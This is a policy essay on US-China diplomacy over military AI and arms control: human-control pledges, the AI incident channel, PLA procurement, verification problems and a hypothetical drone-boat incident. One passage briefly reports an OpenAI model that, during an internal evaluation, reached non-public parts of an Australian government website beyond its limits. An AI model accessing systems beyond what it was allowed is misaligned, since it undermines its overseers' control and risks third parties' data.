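To American arms-control experts, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Wang meant something much broader. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Beijing's included respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, while Washington's emphasised trade and did not mention Taiwan.

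In the unofficial talks of the 2000s, Chinese participants already took the term to refer to the whole U.S.-China relationship, and they suspected that Americans used it to mean preventing China's rise. By 2017 they were more comfortable with it, though the Pacific Forum noted that the two sides still had no common definition. In 2026 China put the phrase forward itself, using it in a way that demanded more of Washington on Taiwan than of the PLA on nuclear weapons.

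Trump also said in May that he was holding back a large arms package for Taiwan as a bargaining chip. This eased, at least for the moment, the grievance the Foreign Ministry had cited for suspending the talks in 2024. If arms sales had been the only obstacle, negotiating on nuclear weapons should then have become easier. But Washington had announced about $11 billion in other sales only five months earlier, and Beijing may not have trusted the pause to last.

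Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a declaration with broad language on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration did not lead to a detailed arms-control agreement, and nobody announced a timetable for one or a way to verify it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

### Military secrecy or the leadership's policy?

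American officials have often concluded that China does not want limits on its forces. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes officials from both the Obama and the first Trump administrations to this effect. An article that the Arms Control Association (2026) published as a Chinese perspective replied that the United States "never took Chinese concerns seriously". Both views attribute China's reluctance to policy rather than to generals keeping information from diplomats.

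There is nevertheless a serious case for blaming the PLA. It has long believed that hiding its capabilities helps to deter stronger enemies. In the 1990s it resisted calls for openness about its budget, doctrine and forces, and it still holds the information that any verification would require. Members of the Chinese delegation said they would recommend official nuclear talks after 2013, but somebody in Beijing must have rejected the idea, and it may well have been a general.

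Sha, the diplomat who fought for the test ban, also argued publicly in 1996 that absolute military transparency was impossible, which suggests that the military's secrecy was not the main obstacle to openness. He treated the two subjects differently because a test ban limited every nuclear power, while transparency would have exposed the weaknesses of a small force. Some diplomats probably did favour openness and complain about the officers, at least in private.

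China has stayed out of nuclear reductions for four decades, under several leaders and many different generals, so its position is unlikely to depend on the PLA keeping diplomats uninformed. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions, and by 2000 Gill and Medeiros thought it might add conditions about the quality of the weapons as well as their number. The United States and Russia have since cut their arsenals by far more than half, and China still has not joined.

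The behaviour of PLA officers is harder to reconcile with the secrecy explanation. Officers from the missile force gave papers at unofficial meetings while Beijing was refusing official ones. They spoke in a private capacity and no doubt stayed within limits, but a military determined to avoid the subject could have stopped them from attending.

Secrecy can also be a deliberate policy. A country with few nuclear weapons has a good reason to hide them, since an enemy that knew where they all were might try to destroy them in a first strike. Civilian leaders can accept this reasoning as readily as generals. It becomes less persuasive as the arsenal grows, because a larger force is harder to destroy even if foreigners know its size.

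In November 2024, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that revealed nothing about China's forces. A promise to exchange data on those forces would better test who is holding China back in arms control. If Xi made such a promise and the PLA then withheld the data from the Foreign Ministry, military secrecy would be the obvious cause. No Chinese leader is publicly known to have promised the United States such data.

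## What has China said on military AI, and who said it?

Since 2021, China has called for weapons that use AI to stay under human control. Its diplomats have made most of the statements, and Xi Jinping has made a few. Since September 2026, a vice-premier who runs trade negotiations has also led China's talks with the United States on AI. The PLA had no visible part in issuing any of the commitments.

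Only one commitment to human control appears in both the Chinese and US governments' published accounts. It dates from November 2024 and covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding, but so far the American account is the only source for it. According to the Chinese account, Xi spoke about human control of AI that day in general terms, without mentioning military decisions.

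### The diplomats' papers

China's disarmament diplomats took a position on autonomous weapons before they took one on military AI as a whole. In April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva on weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous ones, but it did not ask for a ban on developing them. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out that on the same day the PLA's air force released details of a contest for swarms of autonomous drones. The contest didn't contradict the delegation's position, which did not cover development, but either nobody had noticed beforehand that the dates coincided or nobody minded.

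In December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper on military AI to a conference in Geneva. In the paper, China warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the "escalation of conflicts" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). It urged all countries, especially major powers, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI and not to use it to seek absolute military advantage. Its most concrete request was that weapons using AI always remain under human control and that people be able to halt them at any time.

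These were recommendations to every country. China did not name any weapon the PLA would give up or any decision it would reserve for people.

In July 2022 China told the Geneva talks which autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable. Such a weapon would be lethal, carry out its whole task without human involvement, give its operators no way to stop it, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn to go beyond what people expected of it. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, a ban would cover almost no weapons, because few commanders would want one they could not stop. China considered other autonomous weapons acceptable if people could suspend them and they complied with the laws of war.

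That definition suits a military that wants to keep its options open. PLA specialists supplied technical evidence for China's arms-control positions in the 1990s, and they may have helped write this definition too. Or the diplomats may have written it themselves, knowing what the officers would accept.

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Its only request on military AI was that countries, especially major ones, be prudent and responsible. Chinese diplomats had made the same request two years earlier.

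### Three summits and a vote

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible AI in the military domain. China and the United States were among roughly 60 governments that endorsed its short, non-binding call to action. Tan Jian, the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, spoke for China and urged countries to oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and to work through the United Nations. Li had said something similar to the conference in Geneva. The United States also launched its own, more detailed declaration at the summit, which China did not join.

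The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "blueprint for action" with more detail on how armed forces should behave. About 60 governments endorsed it, but China, which attended, did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text, and neither China nor the United States did.

China therefore endorsed the vaguest of the three texts. Its diplomats had reason enough of their own to refuse the later ones, because China has long preferred UN negotiations to meetings that American allies organise. PLA officers may well have objected too. But the United States also stayed out in 2026, and its diplomats and soldiers answer to the same president, so a refusal does not show that a country's military overruled its diplomats.

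China was also cautious at the UN. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with China among 11 countries abstaining. The resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, so a vote in favour would have constrained the PLA very little.

### Geneva, May 2024

When Xi and Joe Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023, the only thing they agreed on AI was that their governments would hold talks about it. Press reports before the meeting had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads.

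The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. By China's account his colleagues came from:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning
- the Cyberspace Administration
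- the office of the party's foreign affairs commission

The list included nobody from the Defence Ministry or the CMC. The foreign affairs commission was the delegation's nearest link to the PLA, because the defence minister had been a member. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side.

The two delegations issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Yang's team could take American questions about weapons back to Beijing, but probably no one at the meeting could have answered them.

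### The nuclear sentence

Earlier that month Paul Dean, a State Department official, had said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to people. He invited China and Russia to do the same. China did so in November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House account quoted by Lonergan.

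The Chinese account included the same point, so there is little doubt that Xi agreed to it. The leaders also called for a prudent and responsible approach to developing military AI. The Americans had now adopted this wording, which was China's from 2021.

The PLA had no visible role in this commitment either, but Xi chairs the CMC as well as leading the party, which gives his word an authority that Li's and Yang's lacked. He also gave up very little. Nobody had produced evidence that China planned to let a machine launch its missiles, and the commitment covers only the decision to use them, not the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Lonergan thinks AI in the two countries' military decision-making could be destabilising even if neither gives a machine control of its nuclear weapons.

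### AI joins the trade talks

In March 2026 the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised the American military's use of AI and warned against giving algorithms power over life and death. He was speaking for the PLA, but his warning was about American forces and does not commit the PLA to anything.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their 2026 summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI risks among the results. The first formal session on AI took place on 20 September, a few days before the Washington summit, during trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices.

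He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles economic relations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation. Bessent led the American one, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names no other Chinese participant and has only one sentence on AI, so a military officer or a diplomat could have attended without the public knowing.

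The Americans wanted to discuss more than commerce, and proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent telling the *New York Times* that it was "very important" for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

China's Commerce Ministry gave the fullest official Chinese account of which channel the session belonged to. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism and that follow-up work would also go through it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The session was the first for the trade negotiators, but Yang and the Americans had already met in Geneva two years earlier.

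There are sensible reasons to use the trade talks, since they had reached their eighth round, and Bessent and He Lifeng knew each other and had their presidents' attention. But a vice-premier has no authority over PLA facilities such as air bases, though he can agree that AI labs should report dangerous behaviour in their models and expect Chinese ministries to make them comply.

### What both governments published in September

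In talks with Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He added that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. The last point was presumably aimed at American limits on chip exports. The ministry attributed these statements to Xi and did not present them as agreed by both sides.

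After the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further, saying that the two leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to prevent misuse together, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Wang thus presented Xi's suggestion about misuse as an agreement between the two presidents, much as the Americans have presented one leader's remark as a shared position.

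The firmest results are those that both governments published separately in nearly the same words. On Friday 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet announcing an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same channel and the same dialogue, with the next round in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

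The two announcements use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Xinhua and the Foreign Ministry kept to AI, and the ministry called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Perhaps Xi politely let Trump use the word he liked, and the White House took this as agreement. If so, the mistake was harmless, but it is a reason to be careful with American reports that Xi agreed to something when no Chinese text confirms it.

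Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. Neither restricts any weapon. She does not count them as arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up military crisis communications. Those are a separate matter for the Office for International Military Cooperation. An accident involving an AI-run PLA drone could arguably belong to either the AI safety channel or the military one.

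### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside an Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen, and China published its account that evening. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

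The same account does record one agreement. The two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for the relationship of strategic stability they had announced in May. Whoever drafted the Chinese text therefore distinguished between what Xi said and what both leaders accepted, and presented AI as something Xi said. The account contains nothing from Trump about AI.

Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not defined the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also attributes the guardrails to Trump's remarks, not to the declaration the two men agreed to with Vladimir Putin that day. Euronews' *Trump rejects global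 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that rules could hold back innovation with Xi's call for human control.

The military understanding first appeared in Bessent's CNBC interview on Friday 20 November, after he returned from Shenzhen. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations come from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

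| Date | Who stated it | What people would control or take part in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | China's disarmament ambassador | Weapons that use AI | Chinese recommendation to all countries |
| November 2024 | The White House and the Chinese government | The decision to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' accounts |
| 24 September 2026 | Xi | AI in general | Chinese account of Xi's own words |
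| 19 November 2026 | Xi | AI in general | Chinese account of Xi's own words |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent | "Any military decisions", then "major military actions" | American account only |

Bessent's three versions would have different effects in a treaty. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. "Major military actions" might not, since a single strike is rarely major. A launch requirement would be satisfied by one officer who orders an operation and leaves the rest to software. Bessent was speaking on television and probably did not mean to propose three different rules, but no published text shows which, if any, the presidents had in mind.

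"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", the term China has used since 2021 and both governments used for nuclear weapons. A lieutenant who approves every target a computer proposes is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

It is also unclear what "SI" covers. Berkowitz took it as the White House's new name for AI as a whole, while EconoTimes reported that it applied to the emerging technologies covered by the September arrangement. If EconoTimes is right, Bessent's understanding might leave out much of the ordinary targeting and navigation software that armed forces already use.

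### How far to believe Bessent

Bessent had been in Shenzhen, and what he described was close to Xi's known views. Three days before his interview, EconoTimes had reported that Bessent expected the American side to raise human authority over consequential decisions in its AI talks with China. So one of the Americans quite likely brought the subject up.

For the same reason, he had an interest in hearing agreement. He called the understanding one of the major achievements of a trip that Reuters judged to have produced few tangible victories. China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed human authority among the topics.

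The simplest explanation for the differing accounts is that an American raised military decisions, Xi repeated what he had said in Washington, that AI must always remain under human control, and Bessent took this as agreement. Both governments would then be reporting honestly. Alternatively, Xi may have agreed explicitly, and Chinese officials may have left this out of their text because they had not settled the wording with the PLA, or because they did not want to publish a military promise in an account mostly about the overall relationship. There is no direct evidence for this.

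The Lima meeting is some evidence against an explicit agreement. In 2024 China was willing to publish a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, the most sensitive weapons it has. If Xi had accepted a similar sentence about major military operations, his officials could have followed that recent example and announced it. But American diplomats had been publicly asking for the nuclear commitment for six months, while the Shenzhen wording may have come up in only one conversation.

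Beijing could still clear this up, but Chinese spokesmen tend to refer back to what their government has already published. On 23 November, when a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun about the three-way meeting with Putin, he began by saying that China had released information on it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). For the bilateral meeting, the information China has released is Xi's general sentence. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

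### Nobody assigned to the channel

Both governments have confirmed that they agreed to the AI incident channel, but neither has said publicly who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what the other side should do after an alert. Bessent has said only that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

It is hard to say, for example, whether Washington would have had to call Beijing about a June 2026 incident that EconoTimes mentions alongside the talks. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model was American and had escaped its limits, but the website belonged to a third country and the harm was apparently small.

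Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless countries share criteria for giving notice and some idea of how to respond. The risk is presumably greatest when the failing system belongs to an armed force. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even that.

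Several Chinese bodies could run the channel. He Lifeng's trade team held the first session, the Foreign Ministry ran the Geneva talks, and the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry know the companies that build the models. Any of them could pass on a warning about a Chinese company's chatbot. If a PLA system failed, they would first have to hear about it from the PLA, and the Foreign Ministry's experience in January 2007 suggests the PLA might not tell them.

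Bessent expected the dialogue's November session to cover both safeguards and incident alerts. As of 17 November neither government had announced a date, and it is not publicly clear whether the session took place later or, if it did, who attended. More is public about the trade negotiators' other work. According to Ng, China's Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November.

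The governments might count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. But the presidents also had to discuss tariffs, farm exports, Taiwan and Iran in their hour together, so they are unlikely to have decided who would answer the phone. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least put Bessent's sentence into a text that they both publish.

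## Would a Chinese commitment on military AI bind the PLA?

If Xi Jinping promises an American president that people will stay in charge of military AI, he commits the PLA politically, because he chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC). The promise changes nothing in PLA units until someone turns it into orders, manuals and contract terms. China's diplomats and trade officials, who have handled nearly all of its talks on military AI, cannot issue any of these and often could not tell whether anyone else had.

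How much the PLA's autonomy matters depends on what China promises. The PLA could honour a general declaration without changing anything, but a limit with inspections would require it to show its weapons to foreigners.

### From Xi's promise to a ship's crew

For a commitment to bind the PLA, Xi would have to issue an order as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC). Officers in its Joint Staff Department would presumably draft the order, and they would have to specify which decisions it covered. "Major military operation", the phrase the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used after the Shenzhen summit, would give a ship's captain very little guidance. Diplomats would know about the order only if the CMC published it or told them.

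Orders from the top can change the PLA's behaviour quickly, as they probably did when risky interceptions of American aircraft fell in late 2023. But pilots can easily understand an order to keep their distance, and American crews can see whether they obey it. An order about software is harder to interpret, and outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the PLA was following it.

The PLA's academies and training staffs would then have to write the rule into manuals and exercises. "A human must decide" leaves out most of what an operator needs to know, such as how many of a computer's recommendations he may approve at once, or what a drone should do when it loses contact with him. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the American research group IAPS, warns that decision aids, which process large amounts of data and recommend actions to commanders, can lead to misidentified targets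 or unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control. It recommends training for commanders as well as operators. Whatever doctrine the PLA publishes won't show diplomats whether crews learn to question the computer or to trust it.

The CMC's equipment department would have to put the same rule into contracts, and it buys from many suppliers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the PLA in 2023 and 2024, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. The industry ministry knows many Chinese technology companies, so civilian officials might learn from suppliers what the PLA had ordered, but probably not how a unit was using it.

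The PLA's leaders would also need to hear when something went wrong. A unit would have to report that its system had ignored an operator, and every headquarters above it would have to pass the report on. The Quincy Institute's crisis manual, which draws on more than fifteen years of simulations and talks with Chinese participants, finds that lower-level officers tend to delay or withhold bad news because they fear punishment or want to hide mistakes. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies made a similar point in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, saying that people in the Chinese system try to avoid being blamed for mistakes or having to report them to their superiors. Diplomats would hear of a failure only if foreigners complained, or if the report reached the top and somebody there chose to share it.

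AI makes honest reporting even harder, because the people using a decision aid may not notice that its advice is bad until somebody acts on it.

If the commitment required proof, the CMC would have to decide what evidence foreigners could see. Diplomats would probably help present that evidence, but they would be vouching for something they could not check.

### What the PLA is buying

PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. It describes a progression from mechanised to networked to "intelligentised" forces, which use AI. The aim is to find weak points in an enemy's forces and strike them quickly. Each human check takes time, so a strict commitment to human control would reduce some of the speed the PLA wants from AI.

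The best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). They collected more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large share of them closely. PLA units asked for software to track ships and submarines, to predict political events from news and social media, and to help commanders plan their response. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One person could supervise such a system but could hardly consider each aircraft's decisions separately.

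Probasco and colleagues think decision aids appeal to the PLA partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. That is a problem for a commitment to human control, because an officer who knows that his superiors bought the software to make up for his weaknesses will hesitate to overrule it. But the Party makes its officers wait for permission even to answer a telephone, so it is unlikely to want a computer to start a battle without authorization.

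The PLA's public AI contracts fit this caution fairly well. More than a third are for unmanned vehicles. Command systems and automated targeting software are among the rarest purchases, and most of these seem meant to support human decisions. The contracts do not suggest that the PLA is concentrating on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch. But secret programmes may differ, and drones that now need an operator could later work without one. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder.

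Procurement requests also show ambitions better than results. Many of these were for small sums and gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests the purchases were experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which products worked or entered service. Other researchers cannot easily check their reading, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. The short deadlines still matter for any agreement, because a unit could probably buy and try out a new system before the academies finished revising a manual.

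### Four kinds of promise

| Commitment | Example | What the PLA would have to do | What Washington could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | People will take part in major military decisions | Perhaps nothing | Almost nothing |
| Duty to notify | China will warn of a malfunction near foreign forces | Report failures quickly and let somebody tell foreigners | Whether a warning came for incidents it already knew about |
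| Limit on a class of systems | No drone boats that attack without human approval | Change designs, contracts and training | How the boats behave in view of its sensors, but not their software |
| Limit with verification | The same limit, with inspections and tests | Show foreigners the boats and their software | Compliance wherever its inspectors can go |

The PLA could accept a declaration on human control immediately, since people already take part in its major decisions. A shared text could also conceal a disagreement. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the US and Chinese governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

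A declaration is still worth having. An engineer or officer who wants more human checks can cite the chairman, which carries weight in the PLA, and American officials can quote the declaration when they ask about a particular weapon.

A duty to report incidents would require the PLA to admit failures at times it had not chosen. China already notifies Russia of missile launches, and it gave Washington some notice of the test in September 2024. But those notices describe plans that senior people have approved, while a malfunction report would disclose somebody's mistake, possibly before anyone knew the cause. The CMC would have to set a reporting deadline, define what counts as an incident and name an officer who could release the facts to foreigners. Washington would detect a breach only if it learned of the incident another way.

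A limit on a class of systems takes a military option away from the PLA. China's 2022 definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons would cover almost nothing, so a limit with any effect would have to cover weapons that commanders might want. The equipment department would have to refuse some requests, and crews would have to train without the option. Cheating would be easy, because a drone boat that waits for approval and one that doesn't can have the same hull, engine and gun. The PLA and the Americans would therefore each worry that the other was cheating.

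Verification is meant to address that fear, but it is especially demanding for a military that has long relied on secrecy. It is also technically difficult for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do, and methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between experts.

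*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology if they had enough access. It suggests inspecting data centres, interviewing staff, protecting whistle-blowers and testing whether the model shown to inspectors is the one in use. Most of the methods it examines need years of further research, and the paper is about AI development, not weapons at sea. A PLA engineer who told American inspectors about a hidden version of a drone's software would probably go to prison as a spy. The PLA could also replace the software soon after it passed a test.

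The two countries could work on verification methods before either agreed to a limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification research one of the safer subjects for rivals to share, because some other safety work could expose secrets or improve a competitor's AI. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits. They also mention that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

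James Andrew Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, doubts that the two countries are ready for limits of any kind. Asked in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, he replied, "The short answer is no", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He cited differing views of the risks and a lack of the data negotiators would need. Probasco and colleagues also think binding commitments on decision aids are unlikely, though they want the two governments to discuss them.

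The promises become harder in this order only if they all concern the same weapons. The PLA might accept a verified ban on a weapon it never wanted more readily than a duty to report every accident with drones it uses daily.

### A drone boat in the South China Sea

Suppose a Chinese navy drone boat armed with a gun stops responding to its operators in the South China Sea and heads for an American destroyer. The destroyer's captain has a few minutes to decide whether to sink it, which is too little time for a hotline to help. The boat stops 200 metres away and drifts. Other Chinese drones are nearby, so American officials urgently want to know whether this was an attack, a test of American reactions or a fault.

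American officials use the AI incident channel. Neither government has said who will staff it, but suppose that in Beijing it rings in a civilian office under He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads the trade talks. The official on duty knows nothing about the boat. For him to give a truthful explanation, several people would have to pass on what they know:

1. The operators tell their commander that they have lost control of the boat.
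2. The commander tells the PLA's Southern Theatre Command.
3. The theatre command tells the CMC's Office for International Military Cooperation.
4. That office tells the party's foreign affairs commission, and the commission's senior official decides whether to inform Xi.
5. The leaders decide what happened, as far as they can tell, and what China will say.
6. Somebody gives the agreed wording to He's office, which sends it to Washington.

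The Quincy Institute thinks reports of a military incident would probably go from front-line forces to the theatre command, then to the Office for International Military Cooperation and the commission, though the beginning and end of this route are guesses. He's office becomes involved only at the end, and it cannot speed up the process much because it has no authority to question the theatre command. It would have to send any question up to He, and the question would then go across to the commission or the CMC.

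An operator who had skipped a safety check might wrongly report, and even believe, that the Americans had jammed the boat's signal. Engineers would need the boat's data to establish the cause, and if American sailors had already hauled the boat aboard, Washington would have better evidence than Beijing. The roles were reversed in a similar case in 2016, when a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the Chinese crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages and then ignored them, and neither side seems to have used the defence telephone link.

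Xi's system may be faster than this list suggests. Well-placed Chinese sources have told outsiders that civilian leaders can now probably watch live video from the scene of an incident, and that urgent intelligence can bypass the normal route. But video of a boat approaching a destroyer doesn't show why the boat approached. In simulations, Chinese leaders first ask who is to blame, whether an accident is plausible, and how close the incident was to Chinese territory or an important political event. These questions take time to answer, and the answers depend heavily on the PLA.

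Routing the channel to the Defence Ministry instead might not bring a faster reply. Under the 2008 agreement on the defence telephone link, a capital that receives a request for a call has at least 48 hours to respond, although senior officials may talk at once if they want to, according to Fortune (2023). The one Chinese military hotline that works without this delay connects battalion and brigade commanders on the Indian border, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Those commanders have a large advantage over an office in Beijing because they know what their own troops are doing.

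A civilian official could still send a useful message on the first night. Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by the researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only hotline that lets the recipient confirm receipt of a message without formally answering it. A junior official could confirm receipt without waiting for the leaders. He might also have standing permission to say that China was investigating, which would be true as soon as he had passed the question on.

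He should not go further until the PLA has told him something. If he called the incident an accident, or denied that the boat was Chinese, and had to correct himself later, the Americans would have less reason to believe his next message. China had to correct itself in this way after the 2007 anti-satellite test.

### Does it matter who negotiates?

A promise from Xi would probably bind the PLA if it meant stopping something obvious. He has removed the most powerful generals in the country, and no officer would lightly ignore a promise he had made in person. China's record on nuclear testing also shows that the leadership can make the PLA accept a limit it dislikes. Xi's word is much less likely to be enough if the PLA has to build something new, such as a system for reporting software faults. His officers would also have to recognise that a drone trial fell under a promise about "human involvement",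 just as Hu Jintao's would have had to connect the J-20 flight with his reported order to improve relations with the Pentagon.

Another view is that the terms will restrict nothing unless PLA officers help to write them. Diplomats and trade officials do not know which decisions PLA software already makes, so they can easily agree to wording that covers none of it. The 2024 Geneva talks give this view some support, since China's list of participants included nobody from the PLA. But officers attended the Strategic Security Dialogue for years without producing an arms-control agreement. They might also weaken the text, as the PLA tried to do during the test-ban negotiations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution puts more weight on the leadership's approval, saying that a "green light from the top in China" matters even if the first talks achieve little.

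Both views are partly right. PLA officers without Xi's approval could describe the problem but promise nothing. If officials had his approval but no officers with them, they could make a promise that nobody in the PLA knew how to carry out. China needs little more than Xi's approval to make a declaration, but the officers become indispensable once it agrees to report incidents.

Some former American officials think talks are worth holding even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said they give Washington "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good reason to talk about Chinese AI in general, but American negotiators will learn much less about the PLA's AI if they never meet anyone who uses it.

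China could fairly reply that the United States has the same problem. The Treasury leads on the American side, and Bessent, like He Lifeng, cannot order an admiral to report a malfunction. China's diplomats are arguably better organised for this subject, since their arms-control department formally covers AI, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility, according to AsiaOne.

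The American armed forces also have failures to report. In spring 2026 they prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, which an analyst had written with a chatbot's help, wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the error. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) describes the incident in Global Times, a party-owned newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but CNN reported it first. Under a duty to notify incidents, Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about a boarding it had called off.

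Human control is not settled in the American forces either. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that their regional headquarters around the world already use decision aids. In one demonstration, 20 people using such a system did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper has written that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but 20 people can check far less than 2,000 could. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how the Americans define control.

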